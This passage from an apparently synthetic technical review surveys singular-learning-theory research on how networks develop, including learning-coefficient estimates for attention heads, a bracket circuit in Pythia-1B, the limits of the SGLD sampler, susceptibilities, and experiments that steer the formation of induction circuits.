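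Changing the data also complicates the estimate, because a minimum of the loss on ordinary text is not usually a minimum of the loss on computer code, so the new landscape generally has a slope at the checkpoint. Cai's formula for a straight slope implies that, at the settings used for the heads ($n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$), the slope lowers the estimate by 4.5 times the squared length of the gradient. Some of the difference between the estimates on two datasets could come from this effect.

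### Curves that separate by function

The heads' curves look alike early in training but diverge later. Heads with the same function tend to have curves of similar height and shape after that point.

Wang and colleagues identified each head's function without using the coefficient. They replaced the head's output with its average over the dataset (mean ablation), collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and looked for patterns in those tokens and in what the head attended to. The first layer has two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token, and five multigram heads. A multigram is a group of tokens, usually three or four, that commonly occur together but not necessarily side by side, such as "prevent … from". The second layer has two induction heads and six multigram heads, two of which specialise in closing brackets, quotation marks and similar pairs.

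Clustering the heads by their curves recovered much of this classification. In the second layer, four different algorithms all separated the two induction heads from the other six. Two heads picked at random from the eight would be this pair one time in 28. The first layer matched the classification less well, since splitting it into two clusters put one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by eye, and the algorithms used each head's curves on both code and the training data.

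Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in a preprint with the same title, report three further training runs. Clusters fitted to the original run mostly sorted the new heads correctly, although in one run a previous-token head was assigned to the current-token group. Two of the four models had only one induction head. Some of the runs had no LM3 stage, when the whole model's estimate falls, whereas Hoogland and colleagues had found one in all five of their runs. The multigram heads' estimates began to fall after LM2 in every run, so this fall was more consistent across runs than the LM3 stage, which it should help to explain.

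In the second layer, heads with higher $\lambda$ estimates had memorised more multigrams, while the induction and bracket heads, which follow simple rules, had lower estimates. This fits interpreting $\lambda$ as the information needed to specify a solution. The multigram count is based on the tokens that ablation affected most, so it is a rough measure of variety rather than a full inventory of what each head stores.

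### Code separates two induction heads

The two induction heads finished with almost the same estimate on the training data, but one had a clearly higher estimate than the other on code from GitHub. Both induction heads had higher estimates on code than on ordinary text, while the second-layer multigram heads had lower ones. Wang and colleagues had expected this, because code often repeats variable names and syntax but contains few common English phrases.

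The gap between the induction heads suggested that one had specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code. Ablating that head supported this, as the examples where performance fell most tended to involve punctuation and special characters, but this evidence comes from inspecting selected examples.

The code-oriented head's curve on code also peaked several thousand steps after the other head's. When the researchers ablated one induction head, the remaining in-context learning developed at about the time the surviving head's curve peaked. Stage LM4 therefore contains at least two events that the whole-model estimate merges into one.

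Other datasets were less informative. For the whole model, estimates on children's stories, encyclopaedia articles, scientific abstracts and several human languages mostly gave the same curve shifted up or down. Wang and colleagues also found that the fall in LM3 flattened out on some datasets and started about 1,000 steps earlier on others. They think the more likely cause was a small increase in $n\beta$, from 23 to 30. If so, the position of a stage boundary depends on a sampler setting unrelated to training.

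### Finding a multigram circuit

A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams, but more complex ones may require heads in different layers to work in combination. Wang and colleagues suspected that these combinations would displace some of the simpler patterns. To look for this displacement, they used the predictions of a trained one-layer model as the data distribution. The refined coefficient then measures roughly how much a head's weights matter for matching that model's predictions.

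Around LM3, this coefficient began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads and rise for those in the second layer. The fall was surprising because ablation suggested that the first-layer heads still helped predict multigrams at the end of training. The researchers proposed that these heads had begun to make fewer predictions of their own and to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer.

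Several other methods supported this explanation. At step 8,500, ablating a first-layer head mainly made the model worse at completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end of training, ablating the same head made the model worse at closing brackets, as did ablating a bracket head in the second layer. Similarly, another first-layer head stopped completing phrases such as "years ago", and a second-layer head did so instead.

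The researchers then used path patching to test the connection between the layers. They ran the model with the first-layer multigram heads' outputs replaced by their averages and recorded the output of the second-layer bracket head. They then inserted this output into an otherwise normal run, so any increase in loss had to come through that head. On sentences with brackets around a quotation, patching raised the loss on the closing bracket from about when they expected the heads' roles to change. With unnested brackets, the effect was small by the end of training.

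The weights gave further support, since during LM4 the second-layer multigram heads came to read more strongly from the directions that the first-layer multigram heads wrote to. Path patching is the strongest evidence, but it covers only one receiving head and one kind of pattern. The refined coefficient suggested where and when to look, but finding out what the heads did required the other methods.

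### The comparison with curvature

At the end of training, simpler measurements compare heads nearly as well as the refined coefficient does. Wang and colleagues found that resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, ranked the heads in very nearly the same order. Ranking them by the trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, gave a similar order.

The Hessian trace was less useful than the refined coefficient for following development. Its curves for single heads were noisier, and its curve for the whole model did not show the boundary between LM2 and LM3 and kept rising after LM4. The researchers took this as tentative evidence that the refined coefficient contains more information than the trace.

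But this doesn't show that the coefficient contains more than curvature. Even on a quadratic loss, the estimate differs from the trace, because each direction can contribute at most $\tfrac12$ however steep it is. A fairer comparison would use the number of curved directions. Wang and colleagues tried this, but in one version they counted only directions with curvature above 500. At their sampler settings, a direction contributes half its full value once its curvature reaches $\gamma/(n\beta)=200/30$, or about 6.7. Their count therefore left out many directions that the estimate would include, so the poor match they found is weak evidence about whether curvature could explain the curves.

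### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues made the fairer comparison in a much larger model, Pythia-1B. They measured all 144 of its components (eight attention heads and an MLP in each of 16 layers) at all 154 saved checkpoints.

The task was to close nested brackets of four types. After "( [ ] {", for example, the correct closing bracket is "}". An algorithm can solve this by keeping a list of the brackets still open, called a stack, and closing the most recent one. Because the algorithm is known, the researchers could calculate what information a circuit would need at each position.

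They identified the circuit by setting each component's output to zero and looking for a small set that could restore most of the performance. They then worked out the roles of its members from attention patterns and further interventions. None of these steps used any geometry. The final circuit has 26 components. Early ones encode the token and update the stack, middle ones read the type of the last open bracket and convert it into an answer, and late ones adjust the prediction.

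Interventions on new strings support this account. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8% when the researchers took the components that write the stack and removed 24 directions that represent it. Removing 24 random directions instead left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The description is still incomplete, because the model retained only 76% of its preference for the correct bracket over a wrong one when the researchers kept just the directions they had named.

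### Adding up curvature and counting directions

The geometric measurements used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $K$, instead of the usual loss. $K$ measures, in nats, how far the altered model's predictions are from those of the checkpoint. It is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the checkpoint is always a minimum and no slope distorts the estimate. However, $K$ measures how easily the predictions change, whether or not they were right.

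Now perturb one component by $rz$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The units are the root-mean-square sizes of the component's weight matrices at the end of training, so $r=0.1$ means moving a weight by about a tenth of its typical size. Averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb E\,K(rz)=r^2A+r^4B+\dots,\qquad A=\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}F.$$

Here $F$ is the component's Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian of $K$ at the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues call $A$ the Fisher trace. The quartic coefficient $B$ is the first correction for a loss that isn't exactly quadratic. For example, a single weight with $K=\tfrac12\mu x^2+cx^4$ gives $A=\mu/2$ and $B=3c$.

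If $K$ is quadratic, each direction of curvature $\mu$ again contributes $\tfrac12 s\mu/(1+s\mu)$ to the estimated coefficient, where $s$ is now the inverse temperature times $r^2$. When $s$ is small, the estimate is approximately $sA$, which is roughly proportional to the total curvature. When $s$ is large, the estimate is about half the number of directions with curvature above roughly $1/s$. The table shows the difference for a component with two directions at $s=1{,}000$.

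| Curvatures | Fisher trace $A$ | Count of constrained directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0.0001 | 2.000 | 0.55 |
| 8 and 0.0001 | 4.000 | 0.55 |
| 4 and 0.01 | 2.005 | 0.95 |

Doubling the curvature of the steep direction doubles the trace but leaves the count unchanged. Constraining a new direction weakly does the reverse.

### Which measure follows a component's role?

The causal effect of a component is how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. Ji and colleagues used rank correlations to compare changes in this effect between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the geometry, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For every measure except the trace, they also controlled for the trace. The table gives medians over components.

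| Measure | All 144 | Circuit (26) | Others (118) | Compared with the model's median effect instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count at $s=10^6$ | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The trace moved with causal effect in 97% of the components, and results were similar on new bracket strings. But the last column shows that pairing a component's trace with the median effect over the whole model worked almost as well as pairing it with the component's own effect. The trace mostly follows a trend that all components share, so it is of limited use for identifying which one is acquiring a role.

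The count is much more specific to its own component, but it barely tracks the circuit's growth. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by acting more strongly along directions the task already constrains, as in the second row of the toy example. The 0.09 is what the count adds after allowing for the trace, so it is not directly comparable with 0.56. Even so, the count would give little warning of a growing bracket circuit.

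The gain Fisher is the curvature of $K$ when one multiplies a component's entire output by a number close to 1. Its excellent result is unsurprising, because setting the output to zero also multiplies it by a number, in this case 0. The two measurements therefore change the component in the same way and differ mainly in how strongly they change it.

A component's curvature also depends on the rest of the network. To see how much, the researchers combined weights from neighbouring checkpoints, taking some parts from the earlier one and the rest from the later. A component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes in its trace, while later parts of the model accounted for 44% and earlier parts for 35%. A bend in a single head's curve therefore doesn't prove that the head itself changed. This also applies to the two-layer model.

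Redundancy among heads is another problem. At step 32,000, disabling all eight first-layer heads together reduced the preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the reductions from disabling each head separately summed to only 0.08. The sum of the eight traces followed the sum of the individual effects (0.71), not the joint effect (0.03).

The researchers also tested whether the estimated coefficient ranks components by importance at the final checkpoint. Its rank correlation with causal effect was 0.64 on bracket strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Among attention heads alone, the correlation on natural text was slightly negative. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, against 5,493 in the synthetic one, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. The correlations also depended on the units of perturbation, rising to 0.86 and 0.56 when the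 researchers perturbed every weight by the same absolute amount.

The choice of units can reverse a trend. For the third-layer MLP, the trace fell from 2.80 to 0.51 over training when measured relative to the final weights, but rose from 0.13 to 0.51 when measured relative to the weights at each checkpoint. The exact $\lambda$ would not depend on this choice.

### Almost nothing beyond curvature

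Ji and colleagues restricted their main measurements to perturbations that preserve the model's behaviour, allowing changes of at most 0.02 nats in its predictions, 0.1 nats in its loss and 2 percentage points in its accuracy. Within this region, $K$ was almost exactly quadratic. At $r=0.025$, its average typically differed from the quadratic approximation by 0.04%. The quartic correction made up about 0.03% of the estimated coefficient at $s=10^4$, and extrapolating to $s=10^6$ gives about 0.2%.

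So at the scales they tested, one could calculate the estimate from the Fisher matrix without sampling. Degeneracy still matters, because a direction with no curvature contributes nothing to the estimate, and the number of constrained directions is itself a measure of degeneracy. But the test found no sign of what distinguishes singular learning theory from a count of curved directions, such as directions in which the loss rises only as the fourth power of distance. The test could have missed very weak fourth-power directions, because they contribute noticeably only at larger $s$.

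The count also kept growing, roughly as $s^{0.6}$ between $10^4$ and $10^6$ and faster beyond that. It would have levelled off at half the number of curved directions if some directions were clearly curved and the rest completely flat. As in Vaintrob's example, there is no gap between large and negligible values, so the count depends on the chosen resolution.

### Chains that leave the neighbourhood

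The other challenge concerns the sampler. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD with the settings of the standard software library, including $\gamma=100$ and a step size of $10^{-5}$. After 160 steps, the typical weight had moved by about three times its root-mean-square size, or nearly seven times with a step size of $10^{-4}$. None of the chains ended in the region where predictions are preserved.

Each step adds noise of size $\sqrt{10^{-5}}$ to every weight. Over 160 steps this accumulates to $\sqrt{160\times10^{-5}}=0.04$, which is larger than most weights in a model of this size. The noise was also hundreds of times stronger than the loss gradient, but the gradient still improved the model on the bracket strings used for sampling, so most of the estimates were negative.

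The researchers' earlier settings, with a much smaller $n\beta$, broke the model instead. Perturbing all its weights with these settings raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.83 nats from guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens.

A stronger pull towards the checkpoint does not solve the problem, because keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size requires a $\gamma$ of about 700,000. At that value, the gradient has almost no effect and the estimate reduces to a multiple of the Fisher trace. Ji and colleagues therefore drew perturbations directly and discarded those outside the region.

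SGLD samples from far away can still be informative. The estimates had a correlation of 0.46, after the usual adjustments, with how well the model represented the distance to the last open bracket, but the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02. The estimates were related to the quartic coefficient, which mostly follows a trend shared by the whole model and doesn't identify a component's role.

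### What carries over to small models

The distances don't transfer directly between models, because smaller models often have larger individual weights. With $\gamma=200$, the prior used for the two-layer model lets each weight move by about 0.07, which could be a large or small change depending on the size of the model's weights.

Dividing the estimate by $n\beta$ gives the average rise in loss during sampling, which is a more direct check. At $n\beta=30$, any estimate above 3 means that sampling raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats on average, the limit in the Pythia study. The estimates for single heads reached well into the tens, and an estimate of 30 corresponds to 1 nat. For the whole model, the estimate rose by 48.9 during LM1 and LM2 at $n\beta=21.7$, so the average rise in loss caused by sampling grew by about 2.25 nats. Training lowered the loss by 3.55 nats over the same period,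 so these perturbations undid a large part of what the model had learned.

The small-model estimates therefore describe the landscape at a coarse scale, far from the limit in which $\lambda$ is defined. This weakens the claim that they measure degeneracy near a minimum, but the empirical findings remain. The induction heads had distinctive curves, code separated them, and ablation and path patching independently supported the interpretations.

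The small-model curves may also reflect more than curvature, because the Pythia result holds for small perturbations and these curves were measured with large ones. In Pythia, perturbing the MLPs by 40% of their typical weight size raised the estimate to as much as 44% above the value expected for a quadratic loss at some checkpoints. The two-layer model has only about half a million attention parameters, so researchers could calculate its curvature spectrum throughout training, insert it into the formula for a quadratic loss and compare the result with each head's curve. Curvature would be enough to explain the curves wherever the two agreed.

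The Pythia study covers one training run of one model on one synthetic task, which the model learned only partly. At the end of training, it chose the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. In most of the other cases it opened another bracket, which was usually allowed. A circuit that forms abruptly, as induction heads do, might constrain new directions instead of strengthening old ones, and the count could then track its formation much better than it tracked this circuit's. The compression experiments on other Pythia models used different sampler settings, so their chains would need a separate check.

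## Predicting and steering development

The evidence so far comes mostly from finished training runs. A theory of development should also let researchers predict new kinds of observation, change development on purpose, and forecast a transition before it happens. Researchers using singular learning theory have had some success predicting new observations and steering development, but none yet forecasting transitions.

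### When a training example matters

The influence of training example $i$ on example $j$ measures how the loss on $j$ changes when $i$ gets slightly more weight. Lee and colleagues define it as $-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and the covariance is taken over the localised posterior around a checkpoint. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together as the model's weights vary, the influence is negative, and giving $i$ more weight lowers the loss on $j$.

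Suppose the posterior is switching between two regions, with a share $\pi$ in one and $1-\pi$ in the other. The covariance then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\text{average covariance within the regions}+\pi(1-\pi)\,a_i\,a_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the difference between the regions' average losses on example $i$. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is largest when the posterior is evenly divided. For example, suppose the new region lowers both losses by 2 nats and the covariance within each region is $-0.1$. When one region holds 99% of the posterior, the influence is about $+0.06$, so example $i$ slightly harms example $j$. At an even split it is $-0.9$, so example $i$ strongly helps example $j$. This is why Lee and colleagues predict that influence can peak or reverse its sign at a transition.

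This derivation doesn't use the learning coefficient. It applies to any posterior with two separate peaks, whatever produced them, so confirming the prediction gives only indirect evidence about degeneracy.

The first test used a two-layer linear network that learned 15 features of eight living things. Such a network learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The "dog" example helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning about animals and plants, but harmed it once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaked as the network learned each new distinction.

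Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining the network without "dog", which gave similar curves. They also removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed the learning of "cat" most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped most. Both times matched the influence curve. The agreement with full retraining is partly due to tuning, because they showed results for the sampler settings that correlated best with it. The timed removals are more convincing because they show directly that the same example can help at one time and harm at another.

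But this is the same kind of network in which saddle-to-saddle dynamics produces stages without any noise. Lee and colleagues also derive the influence curves from Saxe's equations for gradient descent, without using a posterior. Extra weight on an example makes the network learn some modes slightly earlier or later, and an S-shaped learning curve differs most from a slightly shifted copy of itself where it is steepest. So influence should peak at transitions under either account.

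In the language model Pythia-14M, the influence between tokens that complete repeated patterns began to change at about training step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then weakened. Earlier work had found a similar rise and decline in the model's induction circuit. The influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful at first, but soon turned into interference as the model learned to tell them apart.

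The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the details, so Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. Influence between repeated tokens rose suddenly as induction heads formed, while influence between other tokens stayed low. However, the heads' induction scores began to rise just before influence did, so influence confirmed the transition but was not the earliest sign of it.

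### Agents that learn from rewards

Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning. Their version of the free energy formula, which replaces loss with regret, implies that a Bayesian learner should move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. Researchers had already seen stages in reinforcement learning, so the more specific prediction was that the estimated coefficient would rise each time regret dropped.

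The agent is a mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. Reaching it sooner gave a larger reward. There are only 14,520 possible starting positions, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly. They trained 25 networks with a standard policy-gradient method and found three long-lasting policies:

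| Policy | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The estimate rose sharply at both transitions, as predicted. In every run, it also fell gradually late in the third phase, while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this fall to SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. They chose the reward and cheese settings because these most often produced two transitions. With some other settings, the agent skipped the middle policy, which the theory allows.

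The result shows that the rising pattern also occurs outside prediction tasks, but the sampler moved far from the trained weights. At $n\beta=1{,}000$, an estimate of 329 corresponds to an average rise in regret of 0.33. The rules of the game imply a regret of about 0.37 for the second policy. The perturbations therefore undid nearly all the agent's gains since the second phase. Perturbations more easily spoil a policy that depends on more details of the grid, so the estimate could rise for that reason even if the exact coefficient did not.

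Elliott and colleagues connect the middle policy to a concern in AI safety, because an agent whose training stops at that stage looks competent when the cheese is in the corner but goes to the wrong place when it isn't. One possible reason, according to their theory, is that a simpler policy can have a higher posterior probability than the intended one until there is enough data.

### From data to components

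To steer development, researchers need to know which data affect which parts of a network. In 2025, Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced a way to measure this. It adapts the concept of susceptibility from physics, which describes, for example, how strongly a magnet responds to an external field.

Let $\phi_C(w)$ be the rise in loss when only the weights of component $C$, such as an attention head, differ from their trained values. Its posterior average, multiplied by $n\beta$, is the estimate of the component's refined coefficient. Now change the data slightly, so that a small share $h$ consists of one token $y$ in one context $x$. The susceptibility is the response of the average:

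$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big).$$

The second expression follows because the change in data adds $h(\ell_{xy}-L)$ to the loss, so weight settings that predict this token poorly become less probable. Researchers can therefore estimate the response from samples at a single checkpoint, without retraining. If the settings that predict the token poorly also have a high overall loss, the susceptibility is negative, and increasing the token's share of the data lowers the average of $\phi_C$.

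Measuring many components and many tokens gives a table of responses. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) propose using this table in reverse, by choosing a change in the components and solving for the change in the data that should produce it. Suppose that 1% more code moves head A by two units and head B by one, while 1% more prose moves only head B, by one unit. Then 1% more code and 1% less prose would move head A by two units and leave head B unchanged. With thousands of tokens there are many solutions, and the method picks the one that changes the data least.

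The calculation is exact only for tiny changes to the data, and it describes the posterior near one checkpoint. Using it to plan a whole training run requires the response to stay roughly the same for large changes and throughout training.

Hitchcock and colleagues used susceptibilities to make a prediction on a simpler problem. They trained a transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a chain of occupied squares connects the bottom to the top. The susceptibility at critical squares, which must be occupied to complete the connection, suggested that models would learn this skill more easily from sparse grids than from dense ones. New models did learn it sooner when trained on more sparse grids and later when trained on more dense ones.

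The loss and the size of its gradient did not indicate the same choice as clearly, although a comparison between two gradients came closer. A simpler measure, the number of critical squares in a grid, might also have worked. Sparse connected grids probably contain more of these squares because they have fewer alternative routes, and counting them doesn't require examining a network.

### Speeding up and suppressing an induction circuit

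Wang and Murfet tested their method on the two-layer language model from the stage experiments. They measured the susceptibility of all 16 attention heads to each token in part of the training data, then looked for the main directions in which these susceptibilities varied. The first direction accounted for about 96% of the variation. The second accounted for only 2%, but it separated tokens that complete a repeated pattern from other tokens, and the induction circuit from other heads.

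They multiplied each token's loss by a weight that depended on the token's position along the second direction. The weight was 0, 1, 2 or 4 at the induction end and changed smoothly to 1 at the other end. They trained four new models for each of these settings. At 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At 2 and 4, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to the right token. Models with the normal weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, whereas those with a weight of 4 often had three.

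The intervention was not perfectly selective. Removing the induction tokens also changed the heads' responses to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. Every modified model with a reported loss curve did worse on ordinary text than the unmodified one.

This experiment shows that susceptibilities can find data that matter to a circuit, but not that they are necessary for finding them. A model is unlikely to learn to complete repeated patterns if training doesn't reward it for doing so, and a short program can find repeated patterns in text. The measurements also came from a finished model and took about 500 times as much computation as training it. To show that the method adds something, Wang and Murfet would have to compare it with simpler ways of selecting the same number of tokens, such as searching for repeated pairs or choosing tokens whose loss falls most with more context.

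Their supplementary experiments support the same conclusion. When they replaced long runs of spaces with single spaces, a structure that had organised space tokens by run length broke up. When they added long runs of closing curly brackets, a similar structure appeared for brackets. They chose both changes by inspecting the data and a map of the tokens, rather than calculating them.

Lee and colleagues instead varied the timing, multiplying the loss on repeated patterns by four during one 500-step window and comparing the results with an unmodified run. The earliest windows delayed or disrupted the induction circuit. A window at step 2,000 made little difference, and later ones made the circuit form sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about step 7,000. The influence curve from the unmodified run distinguished the helpful windows from the harmful ones.

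That is causal evidence that timing matters, but each window had only one run. Lee and colleagues attribute every difference to timing because all runs shared the same starting weights and data order. However, any early disturbance can change the later course of training. Giving extra weight to random tokens in the same windows would show how much of the delay was specific to repeated patterns. The earliest windows may also have come before the previous-token heads had formed.

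### Choosing between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment involves the learning coefficient directly. The task is to decide whether a string of parentheses, such as "(()())", is correctly nested. A network can check the nesting, or it can count the opening and closing parentheses and check that the totals match. The training data leave out every string on which the two rules disagree, such as "))((", so both rules achieve perfect accuracy. Accuracy on the excluded strings then shows which rule a network has learned, since it is close to 1 for the nesting rule and close to 0 for the counting rule.

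Since the two rules reach the same loss, $\lambda$ should determine which one a network learns, so Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise $\lambda$ more for one solution than for the other. They measured the susceptibility of 1,024 strings in networks that had learned each rule, and found two recognisable types. Almost-nested strings would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end. Almost-equal strings have two extra parentheses of one kind, and for much of the string the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones.

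For each type, the researchers made a new dataset enriched with that type. They predicted how each dataset would change the coefficients of existing networks, then trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Predicted change in the coefficient | Measured change | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | — | — | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Higher for the nesting rule | Higher for the nesting rule, little change for counting | 0.004 |
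| More almost-equal strings | Higher for the counting rule | Lower for both, especially the nesting rule | 0.497 |

All 100 networks learned to count when the data contained more almost-nested strings, and more of them learned the nesting rule when it contained more almost-equal strings. The first result matches the prediction at every step. In the second, the coefficients did not change as predicted, but the difference between them still moved in the intended direction, as did the outcome. Wang and Murfet suggest that the prediction failed because the change in the data was too large for a linear calculation. By their figures, almost-nested strings became roughly 70 times as common and almost-equal strings about 20 times.

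### Was degeneracy responsible?

These experiments compare the modified data only with unmodified data, so they cannot separate the effect of degeneracy from the other effects of the new strings. An almost-nested string is easy for a network that counts, because the totals differ by two, while a network that checks nesting has to follow the whole string and can detect a mistake only at the end. Adding many such strings therefore rewards counting early in training, which alone could make gradient descent settle on that rule.

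The theoretical explanation also has a problem, because changing how common the strings are cannot change the exact learning coefficient $\lambda$ of either solution if both fit every string perfectly. Each string contributes a non-negative amount to the excess loss. Making some strings 70 times as common and others somewhat rarer therefore gives a new loss that lies between two positive constant multiples of the old one, and two such losses have the same $\lambda$. This argument applies here because the new strings could also have occurred in the original data, although real networks only approach a perfect fit.

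The *estimated* coefficient can still change, because at finite settings it depends on how steeply the loss rises. The Bayesian account can also hold in a modified form. If a change in the data makes the loss around one solution steeper, the volume of good parameters there shrinks by a constant factor, which changes the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. That factor can be large in a network with many parameters, and the smaller volume lowers the solution's posterior probability.

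A better control would distinguish between the explanations by using pairs of datasets that are equally hard for the two rules early in training but affect the estimated coefficients differently. If the rules the networks learned varied with the coefficients, degeneracy at the sampler's scale would be a more plausible cause. Researchers could also choose strings by comparing gradients or early losses and test whether this steers training just as well.

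### Forecasting a transition

Researchers can predict that influence will peak at a transition without knowing when the transition will come. According to Barez and colleagues, as of November 2026 nobody had demonstrated a forecast of that timing with the learning coefficient. They add that nearly all evidence for early warning from a network's internals is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished mechanism, define a measure of its progress, and apply it to old checkpoints.

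Forecasting is possible in principle, since other methods have achieved it in limited cases. Barez and colleagues describe a study that fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much sooner the ability appeared. The researchers used this measurement to predict whether the ability would emerge without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

Elliott and colleagues did fit a formula for the time at which their agent leaves its first policy. With $\alpha$ for the share of episodes in which the cheese is placed at random and $\gamma$ for the discount rate, which sets how slowly rewards lose value with delay, the formula is

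$$\text{steps}\approx-180.2+687.9\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Elliott and colleagues' formula matches the observed switch times to within about 9%, but they fitted it after the runs had finished, and it doesn't contain the learning coefficient. In the formula, a larger $\alpha$ also delays the switch, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. They argue that a larger $\alpha$ gives the agent more reason to leave the first policy, which should bring the Bayesian switch forward unless the coefficients change too.

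The free energy formula predicts the timing of this switch poorly. The second and third policies differ by about 203 in estimated learning coefficient and about 0.37 in regret, so the formula predicts a switch at roughly 4,600 episodes. In the run that Elliott and colleagues show, the agent still had the second policy after 2,000 training steps. That would fit the prediction only if each step used at most two episodes, far fewer than is usual for this kind of training.

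A real forecast would have to be recorded before the transition happened. To test such forecasts, one could train 40 small language models with different learning rates, starting weights and amounts of repeated text. If induction heads always formed at the same step, anyone could predict that step from earlier runs, so the models need to vary. Some should never form induction heads, either because they have one layer or because their data contain no repeated patterns. A rule that treats every dip in the estimated local learning coefficient as a warning would raise a false alarm in the one-layer models, where the estimate also falls during training.

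The researchers would use half of the models to develop the forecasting rule. They would then fix the rule, the sampler settings and the attention score at which a head counts as an induction head. They would train each of the other 20 models to a chosen step, well before the heads usually form, and stop. Using the checkpoints up to that step, they would publish the probability that induction heads will form in the next 5,000 steps and a range for the step at which they will form, before continuing training.

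The researchers would also need to compare the forecasts with baselines that use the same checkpoints. These could use the average date in the first 20 models, the loss curve, the growth of previous-token heads, the gradient norm and the curvature. If adding the estimated coefficient improved the best baseline forecast, the coefficient would contain advance information that the other measures lack. To also test the Bayesian explanation, the researchers would have to derive the rule from the free energy formula instead of fitting it to earlier runs, and predict how the date moves when they change the batch size or the learning rate.
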